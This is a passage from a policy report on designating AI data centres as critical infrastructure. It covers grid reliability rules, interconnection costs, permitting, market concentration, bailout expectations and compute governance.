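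A 2015 law defines critical defence facilities as places that are vital to national defence and vulnerable to losing outside power. Under the order, the power plants and lines serving a designated data centre would count as defence critical electric infrastructure. The energy secretary could then order utilities to protect or restore them, but only after the president had declared a grid security emergency. The law limits such emergencies to events such as cyberattacks, physical attacks and solar storms. An ordinary power shortage in a heatwave wouldn't qualify, so the designation probably wouldn't keep a data centre running while its neighbours lost power. The law also makes the owner of the protected facility pay the extra cost of emergency measures taken for it.

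The status depends on a site's connection to the Energy Department, which is a poor guide to how much the public needs the site. A campus on department land could be eligible even if it only trains models, while a commercial site that serves dozens of hospitals might not be.

The order sets deadlines for building reactors but none for designating data centres. It gave the secretary 90 days to choose reactor sites and set a target of having the first reactor running within 30 months, by late November 2027. In July 2025 the department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge and Idaho National Laboratory, for AI data centres and power projects. But that choice doesn't make the data centres critical defence facilities. The reactors may matter more to other grid customers than the designation does, because a campus with its own new power plant takes less from the grid.

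### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas took the opposite approach a month later. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* makes large new users easier to cut off, in three ways:

- Utilities must be able to cut off customers on the high-voltage network during load shedding, and must install any equipment this needs before the customer connects. The rule covers only customers connected after 31 December 2025.
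- Sites above 75 MW may have to help before ordinary customers lose power, if they have backup generators that can meet at least half their demand. Once the grid operator has used nearly all the help it can buy, it can have the utility make them start their generators or use less.
- The operator must also set up a voluntary scheme that pays sites of 75 MW or more to reduce demand, with at least 24 hours' notice.

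A federal critical infrastructure designation wouldn't exempt a data centre from the compulsory cuts, even though Utility Dive described them as applying to "non-critical" consumers. The exemption covers natural gas facilities that the state has designated as critical and any "critical load industrial customer", a term from an older Texas law for an industrial customer for whom losing power would create a dangerous or life-threatening condition on its own premises. Site T would almost certainly not qualify. Site I probably wouldn't either, because the patients who depend on it are in hospitals elsewhere. The rule on backup generators has no such exemption.

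The law never mentions training or inference, but it treats both sensibly. An inference site with generators can keep serving its customers when it is cut off from the grid. A training site with no generators for its chips, like Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, stops and restarts later. Owners can decide how much continuity is worth paying for without taking power from anyone else in a shortage. But the law doesn't excuse violations of emissions limits, so a site with diesel generators might not be able to run them through a long emergency.

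The compulsory cuts have little track record because they cover only recent connections and operate only in emergencies. The rule may not cover part of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, because its first buildings were running in 2025. But during a winter storm in January 2026, the energy secretary used a separate emergency authority to let the Texas grid operator call on data centres' backup generators as a reserve.

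PJM has found it harder to put large users at the back of the queue. In October, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of its plan for them (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The plan included curtailing large users that didn't bring matching new generation. FERC objected that this intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. Texas had an easier path because its legislature made the rule and most of the state has its own grid, which FERC generally doesn't regulate. Elsewhere, putting Site T at the back of the queue may require state and federal regulators to cooperate.

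### How clusters can endanger the grid

A large cluster can also cause trouble for other customers even when there is plenty of power. After a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia on 22 July 2026, data centres using about 3,800 MW switched to backup power. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation by a PJM engineering manager, calls this the largest such event PJM has had. Smaller ones happened in July 2024 and February 2025.

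The likely sequence is:

1. A fault lowers the voltage across a wide area for a fraction of a second.
2. Battery systems at data centres detect the dip and disconnect from the grid to protect the computers.
3. Many sites use similar settings, so they disconnect almost together.
4. Power plants are suddenly producing more than anyone is using, which pushes up the grid's frequency and voltage. If these rise too far, generators may shut down to protect themselves, and the surplus becomes a shortage.

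The lost demand in July was more than six times Site T's. The grid took about ten minutes to stabilise fully, according to the head of a company that monitors it with sensors (McLaughlin, 2026, *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*). His customers in northern Virginia noticed flickering lights and noises from their refrigerators. PJM reported large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effect on reliability. The event was still a warning, because the largest loss had more than doubled in two years, from about 1,500 MW in 2024.

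The backup systems that continuity rules usually require were part of the problem. A government that made every cluster install batteries and generators, without controlling when they take over, could protect the clusters but make the grid less stable. A "ride-through" requirement would address this by making sites stay connected through brief dips. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reported that PJM was considering one in August. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) argued that the investigation into the 2024 event shows why mandatory rules are coming quickly.

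Training can also make demand swing without any fault on the grid, because the chips slow down together while they exchange results. If Site T's chips used a third less power during each exchange, the campus's demand would drop by 200 MW and jump back at every step. If a single broken chip stalled the run, demand could drop further. Inference causes smaller swings, because millions of separate requests mostly even out. Energy storage like Fairwater Atlanta's can smooth the swings, but the neighbours need to know that an owner has installed it.

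### What NERC and FERC have required

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, which become binding once FERC approves them. Until recently, none were specifically for data centres. In September 2025 NERC sent utilities and grid operators an alert about large electricity users, and their answers showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for handling computing sites. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued its strongest kind of alert. It had seen large drops in demand and oscillations that happened within seconds, too fast for operators to respond, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

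The May alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions. They include working out how much computing demand could disappear at once, testing sites before they start up, and installing equipment to record how sites behave during a disturbance. Recipients had to report their progress by 3 August, but they faced no penalty for taking none of the actions. The alert placed no obligations on data-centre owners.

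NERC is one of the few bodies to ask what a site's computers are doing. Its alert advises planners to find out whether a facility does training, inference or something else, and the percentage of each if it does several. It also treats a major change of use as a reason to review the site again. Repeat reviews would suit Site M better than a permanent label, although a planner would need a sensible definition of "major" for a campus whose mix of work changes every week.

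FERC made the work compulsory in its order *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), issued six days before the Virginia event. NERC had until 31 December 2026 to file its first standards, and by the same date FERC expected rules on which companies must register. A plan for further standards is due by 1 March 2027. The first standards would apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). An early draft of the registration rules had a threshold of 20 MW. NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*), but NERC's standards won't bind anyone until FERC approves them.

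Site T and Site I would both be well above 50 MW, and so would a large cryptocurrency mine. Hardly anyone thinks such a mine is critical infrastructure, but it could disrupt the grid in the same way. A government can therefore impose duties like these on a site because of the danger it poses to others, without deciding that the site is vital or giving its owner anything in return.

### Who pays for the connection

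An owner trying to build quickly may value an early grid connection more than protection from a rare blackout. US grid operators can take more than four years to process a large connection request. If designation moved Site T up the queue, a factory or a housing development might wait longer, even if there were never a blackout.

Other customers may also pay for the wires. Suppose a utility builds a $600 million line that only Site T needs. The line would cost $200 per customer if three million customers split the bill. If the site's owner paid instead, it would add less than 3 percent to the price of a $23 billion campus. There is little reason for the customers to pay, because they get almost none of the benefit.

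Regulators are moving towards making large electricity users pay towards grid costs. In Texas, Senate Bill 6 requires them to contribute to the cost of their connection and pay at least $100,000 for an initial study. In June 2026, FERC issued six orders requiring regional grid operators to defend or change their rules. Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* explains that each order includes a preliminary finding that the existing rules appear unreasonable or discriminatory. The orders encourage standard agreements for large users to contribute to the costs they cause, but they don't apply to utilities outside the regional grids, according to Linklaters.

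The grid operators filed their proposals in November. PJM proposed studying new users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on flexible demand, cost transparency, and rules for large users that bring their own supply.

The owner of a training campus might do better to accept being cut first in return for an earlier connection than to seek priority. FERC has already moved PJM in this direction for sites next to power plants. Certrec's *FERC Directs Nation’s Largest Grid Operator to Create New Rules* describes several kinds of transmission service that customers there will choose among, including some that the operator can interrupt. Site T's owner could accept an interruptible connection fairly easily, because training tolerates pauses. If designation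 came with a legal right to uninterrupted power, the owner would lose one of its best means of negotiating an earlier connection.

### Permits, moratoria and trespass laws

Big AI projects can already get faster federal permits without being designated critical infrastructure. Executive Order 14318, signed in July 2025, directs agencies to speed up environmental reviews for data-centre projects that add more than 100 MW of demand, and to make federal land available to them. The order's help is limited on private land, where counties and cities usually control zoning and states issue many environmental permits.

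Local governments can stop a project that the federal government supports. Coweta County in Georgia paused new data-centre applications in 2025 while it rewrote its zoning rules, and in early 2026 legislators in several states, including New York, proposed statewide pauses. Adding AI to the federal list of critical infrastructure sectors wouldn't override such pauses. A lead agency could tell a county that a campus mattered to national security, but the county could still refuse to approve it. Congress could pass a law that overrode local zoning, though that would remove residents' main opportunity to bargain over noise, water and power lines.

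Critical-infrastructure status can also affect protesters. In 2017, after the protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline, Oklahoma raised the penalties for trespassing at critical infrastructure. Someone who enters a listed site intending to damage it or disrupt its work commits a felony. The original list included refineries, power plants, water-treatment works and telephone switching offices, but not data centres. Other states have passed similar laws with their own lists, and it isn't clear how many now cover data centres. Federal designation wouldn't change the lists, but it would give state legislators an argument for extending them.

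Extending these laws would probably do little for security, because anyone who tries to bomb a substation already faces a long prison sentence. The laws would most likely deter protesters who would otherwise risk a small fine for blocking a gate, and who may be protesting the same electricity bills or power line that the county is arguing about.

### Special Compute Zones

In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes faster permits for companies that improve their security. He suggests choosing areas where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 GW. These might include federal land, where local control is limited, and retiring coal plants, which already have grid connections.

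Inside a zone, the government would shorten environmental reviews, help to finance new power plants, and use the Defense Production Act to prioritize orders for transformers and gas turbines. In return, companies would have to meet security requirements strong enough to resist foreign states. The government would help by developing standards, screening staff, testing defences and putting operators in touch with intelligence agencies.

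Fist argues that AI companies are racing each other, so one that spends enough to keep out China's best hackers may fall behind. If the security comes with faster construction, that company no longer falls behind. This arrangement addresses the theft of model weights, which designation alone doesn't. A president could also start without a new security law, since the duties would be conditions of loans and other federal help. For a new campus like Site T, it's a better bargain than designation as a sector, which would give the owner some help but require almost nothing of it.

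However, the government has already given away part of its side of the bargain. Fist wanted a new executive order that required security in exchange for speed. The July 2025 order offers faster permits without a general requirement to protect model weights. A company that can get most of the speed without expensive security conditions has less reason to accept them. The government would now have to offer something scarcer, such as a loan or a place at the front of the queue for a turbine.

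Giving a compute zone that place in the queue makes another buyer wait longer. Fist puts the wait for a transformer at one to two years and reports that the largest maker of gas turbines has sold out beyond 2030. If a compute zone takes the next transformer, a utility that needs one for a new hospital or an ageing substation has to wait. That delay wouldn't appear in any government budget, so officials would need to check who was next in line before using their power to prioritise a compute zone.

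The 5 GW threshold is also far too high to cover most of the problem. New Carlisle, Abilene and the two Fairwater sites together have less than 3 GW of IT power. At Epoch's rate, a 5 GW cluster would cost about $190 billion, which only a few of the richest companies could afford. A lower threshold would let more companies accept the same security duties.

Zones would suit training much better than inference, since a company can put a training campus wherever there is power. But a company might train a model under guard in a zone and then copy the weights to 20 ordinary inference sites. The security conditions would have to apply at every site that held the weights, including Site I, for as long as the model was worth stealing. The government could write these conditions into a loan or a lease, but they would be much harder to add after the permits had been issued and the campus was running.

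## Would designation entrench a few large operators?

Designation could entrench the largest operators, mainly if it brought costly duties at every site or led people to believe that the government wouldn't let the owners fail. Sector status alone wouldn't create those duties and would encourage that belief only slightly. The market is already concentrated because very few companies can afford a frontier campus.

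### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had about a quarter and Meta about a tenth, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). These figures cover all AI chips, including those used to select adverts and videos, so ownership of frontier clusters is probably even more concentrated.

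The biggest users are a different group. The December 2025 estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column draws on Epoch's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Computing used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
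| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the 16 million that Epoch estimates were running. If new chips took longer to install than Epoch assumes, only 12 million may have been running, and the five would have used about half of them. Either way, computing power is less concentrated among users than among owners.

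That may not last. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing capacity in 2025, while the world total tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 percent of the total and kept growing a third faster than everyone else, they would have about 80 percent within five years. It blames their buying for much of this year's 30 percent rise in GPU rental prices, which smaller developers also pay.

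If designation placed duties on sites, the owners would have to meet them, and users such as OpenAI and Anthropic would pay mostly through higher rent.

Montgomery's written testimony for the House hearing in April gave Amazon, Microsoft and Google 63 percent of the data-centre market, and CyberScoop repeated the number. But the testimony cites a software vendor's blog post about cloud providers, and the figure matches Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), which measures business spending on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2025. That spending includes ordinary storage and databases and leaves out Site T, the training campus whose owner sells nothing, so the figure doesn't show who controls AI clusters. *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, from CRN, gives the same three companies 67 percent, possibly of a slightly different market, but that figure doesn't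 show who controls AI clusters either.

### Who makes the entrenchment argument

People with very different politics worry about entrenchment. Competition advocates mostly fear public favours for big companies, while venture capitalists mostly fear rules. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer's report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse bailouts if the AI boom collapses. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in start-ups, argued in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) that bad government policy had become the biggest threat to small technology companies.

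Neither group was writing about critical-infrastructure status, so applying their argument to designation requires showing how the status would favour big companies. It could do so through compliance costs, access to power and intelligence, influence over the rules, or the expectation of a rescue.

### Compliance costs

Suppose, for illustration, that security duties cost $20 million a year at a site of any size. The table compares that figure with each site's capital cost, spread evenly over five years.

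| | $24 billion site | $200 million site |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate IT power at Epoch's rate | 630 MW | 5 MW |
| Capital cost per year | $4.8 billion | $40 million |
| Assumed compliance cost per year | $20 million | $20 million |
| Compliance as a share of capital cost | 0.4% | 50% |

The cost would barely affect the large site's owner but would probably lead the small site's owner to close or sell. Including electricity and staff in annual spending would lower both percentages, but the gap would still be very large.

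The assumption that both sites pay the same is the weak point. A small site needs fewer guards and cameras, though it may need the same audit and round-the-clock team watching for intruders. If only $5 million of the cost were fixed and the rest rose in proportion to the site's value, the small site would pay about $5.1 million, which is still a serious burden at 13 percent of its annual capital cost.

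A start-up that rents its chips would be much better off. If the owner of the $24 billion site passed on the whole cost, a start-up spending $10 million a year there would pay about $42,000 more. Heavy duties could therefore push small developers to give up their own data centers and rent from large cloud providers. They could still train models, but fewer companies would own the computing power.

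Newer, mid-sized cloud companies are probably most at risk. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports that CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out GPUs, grew from almost no cloud revenue to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in two years. At that rate, a single $20 million programme for the whole company would cost 0.3 percent of its annual revenue. If it had 30 sites and each needed its own $20 million programme, the cost would be 10 percent. A regulator could avoid much of this harm by letting a company use one security team and one audit for several sites.

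### What compliance rules did elsewhere

The best measurements of how regulation affects market concentration come from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies. A week after enforcement began, the websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. Google and Facebook gained the most.

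Most of the overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. Customers made the choice in this study, which suggests a danger that the compliance example misses. A hospital might likewise choose a designated cloud company because the label looks safe, even if an undesignated rival were equally secure.

The effect on small companies can be much larger. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel's *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019, and found that the law led about a third of them to leave and that the number of new apps entering fell by half. This is a poor guide to clusters, since many apps are made by one or two people with almost no budget. It is more relevant to a sector covering the whole AI industry, as ARI proposes, if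 that sector were later subject to binding duties.

FedRAMP, the US government's security approval programme for cloud services, is a closer comparison but weaker evidence. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found that agencies' use of approved services grew by about 60 percent between July 2019 and April 2023, and that estimates of the cost of approval varied widely. Neither finding shows what the market would have looked like without the programme.

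Companies applying to FedRAMP traditionally needed a federal agency to sponsor them, which favoured those that already had government customers. In 2025 the programme began testing a faster route that needs no sponsor. A designation regime should likewise let any company apply for the security help without a government sponsor.

### Access to power and intelligence

If designation brought priority for electricity or permits, designated operators would have an advantage because undesignated rivals would have to wait longer to build. The federal order on faster permits already gives big companies this advantage, since a company with $200 million can't afford a 100 MW site, which would cost about $3.8 billion.

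Unlike electricity in a shortage, threat intelligence can be given to one company without leaving less for others. If officials know that foreign hackers are exploiting a flaw in a common type of server, they can warn 50 companies with little more effort than warning five. Telling more people does make a leak more likely, which is some reason to keep the group small. But officials could vet a few staff at each smaller company, or send everyone a version that omits how they learned of the flaw, so they wouldn't have to exclude small companies.

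### Seats on councils

Large companies can also use an official council to shape the rules. They can spare staff for meetings, and officials may come to see the industry's problems the way those companies do. Under the new ANCHOR-CI system, CISA's director chooses the members, so a smaller company isn't guaranteed a seat.

However, the largest companies don't need designation to be heard. Cawley (2026), in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*, reported on an alliance whose first task is to stop states from blocking AI data centres. A council that published its members and its advice might make this influence a little easier to monitor, but ANCHOR-CI's exemption from the open-meetings law removes much of that benefit.

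The electricity industry has a partial remedy. NERC divides the companies and groups that vote on its draft standards into ten segments, including one for small electricity users, so the biggest utilities can't simply outvote everyone else. An AI council could give separate votes to small cloud companies and to customers such as hospitals. This would matter most if the council's advice became the basis of binding rules.

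### The OpenAI backstop dispute

The expectation of a public rescue could help big companies even if the government never spends anything. If lenders think the government will repay a company's debts, they charge it less interest, while its smaller rivals pay the full rate.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described roughly this benefit in early November 2025. She said a government backstop "can really drop the cost of the financing" and let a company borrow more against its assets. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reports that she replied "Exactly" when the Wall Street Journal asked whether she meant a federal backstop. In a 27 October letter to the White House science office, OpenAI (2025) had already described plans for more than $400 billion of investment over three years.

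Friar retracted the remark that night, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". The next day David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that there would be no federal bailout because the country had at least five major frontier model companies: "If one fails, others will take its place" (The Blaze). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did "not have or want government guarantees" for its data centres (Tom's Hardware). Officials told Bloomberg Government that the idea was not under consideration (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

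In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren said OpenAI had been pressing for wider tax incentives and loan guarantees for AI companies. In January, a statement from Senator Warren's office (2026) quoted her as saying that the government should use such tools to support "critical industries", but not in ways that leave taxpayers with the risk and investors with the profit. Designation could therefore help a company seeking a loan guarantee, because the company could point to its official status as critical, even though that status gave it no right to the guarantee.

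### From backstop to ownership

Since then, the debate has moved from guarantees towards government ownership. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies, which he called "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). A month later, The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) described a proposal to give the government shares without it paying cash. Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026) suggested that the stake could improve the company's relations with the administration and prevent a public backlash.

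In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading labs but said of taking stakes in them, "I might." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company.

The public could profit from the proposed government stake in OpenAI, but the stake would probably do more to entrench one operator than adding AI to the list of critical infrastructure sectors. A government that owned $42.6 billion of OpenAI's shares would lose that value if the company failed, so lenders might reasonably expect it to step in, even though owning shares wouldn't commit it to a rescue. It would also be regulating the rivals of a company it partly owned.

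Some House Democrats want Congress to rule out bailouts for AI companies. On 28 October, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters unveiled a resolution under which insolvent AI companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). It also asks for more disclosure of the industry's debts. The resolution would not be binding, so a future Congress could ignore it in a crash.

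In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) argue that a disguised AI bailout is already under way. They borrow the term "covert bailout" from the law professor Cheryl Block, who used it for help such as looser regulation or protection from competition. Their main example is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a permitting bill that had passed the Senate and was before the House in late November. They acknowledge that the bill does not explicitly charge taxpayers for a bailout.

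It is a stretch to call faster permits a bailout, since healthy companies benefit from them too. Another of their examples is stronger. In the summer, the Securities and Exchange Commission signalled that it would exempt some data-centre debt from important rules on packaging and selling loans. If that spreads risky debt through pension funds and banks, the government will face much more pressure to rescue the borrowers, whether or not their sites are designated.

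### What banks show about expected rescues

Banking has the longest record of lenders expecting governments to rescue companies. In *Quantifying Structural Subsidy Values for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013), Kenichi Ueda and Beatrice Weder di Mauro used credit ratings to separate a bank's own strength from the support that rating agencies expected it to receive. They estimated that this expected support lowered big banks' borrowing costs by about 0.6 percentage points at the end of 2007 and 0.8 points at the end of 2009.

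An owner that borrowed $15 billion to build a $24 billion campus would save $90 million a year from a 0.6-point discount on its interest rate. That is more than four times the assumed $20 million compliance cost, so designation could leave the owner better off even with strict duties. An AI company would probably get a smaller discount, because it holds no insured deposits and governments have no history of rescuing its industry.

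The discount can also shrink. GAO's *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014) compared the bond costs of large and small American banks using 42 statistical models. Large banks had lower borrowing costs in all 42 models for 2008 and 2009, but higher costs in more than half of them for 2011 to 2013. Between those periods, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created a way to wind up a large financial company that was failing and made big banks plan for their own failure. The timing doesn't prove that the law caused the change, since markets had also calmed down.

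Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt (2015) come closest to testing the effect of the label itself. They studied how share prices reacted to the new international rules for the biggest banks. The rules lowered the banks' value, but the official announcement of which banks were "globally systemically important" partly offset the loss. Investors seem to have expected some benefit from being on the list.

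Still, companies outside banking have fought to stay off such lists. The insurer MetLife sued to overturn its designation as systemically important and won in 2016. GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, sold so much of its business that regulators removed its designation the same year. Both evidently thought the duties outweighed the benefits of designation. When large AI companies ask for designation, officials should therefore check whether the companies' proposals include any duties.

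An AI regime could copy the banks' failure plans at fairly low cost. Bankruptcy doesn't have to stop a service, because a company can keep operating while a court restructures its debts. The regime could require the owner of Site I, the cloud company's inference site, to hold enough money to run the hospitals' services for, say, six months while the hospitals moved them elsewhere. The government could then let the owner fail. Site T has no customers to protect, so if its owner failed, officials would mainly need to control who bought the model weights.

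### Would a size threshold protect small companies?

A size threshold is the simplest way to address the compliance problem. If duties began at 100 MW, the $200 million site would pay nothing, and the smallest site covered would pay 2.6 percent of its annual capital cost, assuming compliance costs $20 million. With a 10 MW threshold, that share would be 26 percent. Britain's bill starts at 10 MW for owner-occupied sites and 1 MW for others, so its duties need to cost small sites much less than $20 million.

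Size thresholds can discourage companies from growing. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, banks faced stricter rules at $10 billion and $50 billion of assets. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found that banks just below those thresholds grew more slowly after the law passed. In 2018 Congress raised the $50 billion threshold to $250 billion. A cloud company might similarly build two 90 MW sites instead of one 180 MW site to stay outside the regime, even though two sites would cost more. Counting a company's total computing capacity would prevent that, but it would also bring in companies with many small sites.

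A threshold also works better for duties than for help. If small companies are left out entirely, they lose the warnings and free security advice. A government could impose costly duties only above a high threshold and offer warnings and advice to companies of any size.

Exempting small operators wouldn't suit security duties tied to model weights, because every copy has to be protected. The developer that supplies the weights could spare a small company the cost by paying for their protection, or by keeping them on its own servers and selling access.

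### Does the cost of entry make the argument irrelevant?

Supporters of designation can reply that the cost of building a frontier cluster already keeps almost everyone out. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and a company that can raise $24 billion for a campus can afford another $20 million a year for security. This reply is convincing at the very top of the market, where compliance costs wouldn't decide who trains the next frontier model.

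Designation could entrench large operators by making it harder for smaller cloud companies to grow. CoreWeave's growth shows that a new company can still become a large owner of chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier mostly by renting. A smaller cloud company starts with smaller sites, where fixed costs are hardest to absorb. If duties stopped such companies from growing, developers would have fewer companies to rent from. Rent is already a big part of competition between developers. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, whose owner makes a rival model.

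The capital barrier also does not ease the worry about rescues. If only a handful of companies can afford the largest sites, the failure of any one would be more alarming, and lenders would have more reason to expect a rescue.

### Portability and open access

Regulators could also accept that the market will stay concentrated and limit how the big owners use their position. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman make the fullest case for this in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Their proposals, which draw on the law of railways, telephones and electricity, include keeping companies that supply computing from competing with their customers, requiring suppliers to treat all customers alike, and having the government provide some computing.

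The table of users shows why equal treatment is needed. Google rents chips to Anthropic and owns DeepMind, which competes with Anthropic. In a shortage, Google could serve its own lab first or raise Anthropic's price. A rule requiring equal terms would forbid both, but a regulator would struggle to tell favouritism from an ordinary bulk discount.

Full utility regulation, with the government setting prices, is harder to justify. Governments regulate power lines this way because building a second set beside the first would be wasteful. In 1996 FERC made American utilities open their transmission lines to competing generators for much the same reason. But several companies can and do build AI clusters at the same time. Sacks's remark that others would replace a failed company is an argument against rescues, and also against treating any one cluster as a utility.

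Portability is a more modest remedy. The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch providers since September 2025, and from January 2027 providers may not charge for switching. Such a right would help Site I's hospitals move their records and software. But it wouldn't provide spare chips on the day of a failure, and a model tuned for Amazon's chips may need weeks of engineering before it runs well on Nvidia's.

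None of this fits Site T well, because its owner has no customers to treat equally. A government could ask for a share of the campus's capacity in return for a privilege such as faster permits. Five percent of Site T would be 30 MW, or about 36,000 H100-equivalents at Fairwater Atlanta's density. That would be a lot of computing for university researchers, and it would cost the owner about $230 million a year. But every outside user would have a reason to connect to the campus, and Site T's strongest protection is that almost nobody needs to. The owner could instead provide the same amount of computing at a separate site, well away from its most valuable model weights.

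## How would designation connect to compute governance?

Compute governance means overseeing AI by tracking, limiting or setting conditions on access to the computing power it needs. Designation could help by giving officials a list of the largest sites and, with a further law, the right to inspect them. It wouldn't show what a company was training or let officials stop a dangerous model. Several bills now before Congress would do both, but they deal mainly with developers and models rather than data centers.

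### Why computing power is a point of control

An AI model is the product of data, algorithms and computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that computing power is the easiest of the three to govern. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm and send it abroad at almost no cost, whereas a chip is a physical object that can only be in one place. The paper lists four useful properties:

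- Computing power is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large building that uses a lot of electricity.
- It is excludable, because a government or supplier can keep chips from a particular buyer.
- It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and calculate what they can do.
- It comes from few suppliers. A handful of companies design the chips, manufacture them, or build the lithography machines that manufacturing depends on.

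These properties let governments see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets to build it, and enforce rules by withholding chips. The paper's 19 contributors, some of whom worked at OpenAI at the time, disagreed about which of these uses of compute would be wise. Designation would mostly help governments see who is building advanced AI.

Outsiders can find a frontier site fairly easily, but they can't see from above what its chips are doing, or even whether they are switched on. Epoch AI followed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin in satellite pictures from the first land clearing in July 2023, and later spotted Microsoft regrading the ground for a new nine-building layout. But when the first building looked complete in January 2026, Epoch had to rely on Microsoft's announcements to tell that it wasn't fully running.

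Exclusion has proved less reliable. ARI reports that Shenzhen University, which is linked to the Chinese state, used Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips by renting them through AWS. At hearings in early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that he said he had been unaware of any diversion. Senator Warren asked whether he had really "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped there, as he had told Bloomberg. With a chip registry, one of the ideas in the 2024 paper, officials would not have to rely on the seller's account.

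### The main criticisms after 2025

Sastry and colleagues raise most of the objections themselves. The most serious is that better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, so a limit on compute gradually stops limiting capability.

This objection has become stronger. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), with 37 billion of its weights active for each one. A common rule of thumb puts the computation at six operations per active weight per token:

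6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

DeepSeek trained V3 with about a thirtieth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that American proposals usually set as the threshold for frontier models, yet in DeepSeek's tests it came close to the leading closed models of the time. Still, the developers with the best models are also among the biggest users of chips. Computing power therefore remains a good predictor of who will reach a new capability first, though it is much less useful for predicting who will have it a year or two later.

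Developers also now get more of a model's ability from post-training and from letting it work longer on each question. A rule that counted only pre-training would miss both. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) partly addresses this by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's compute total. It doesn't count the compute used to run the finished model, so the same model could become more capable at Site I, the cloud company's inference site, without crossing any threshold.

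Regulating clusters cannot address the risks from small specialised models. A model trained on biological data might help someone make a pathogen, even if training it took far less computing power than training a chatbot. Sastry and colleagues accept that such cases need other tools, and recommend excluding small-scale computing from compute governance.

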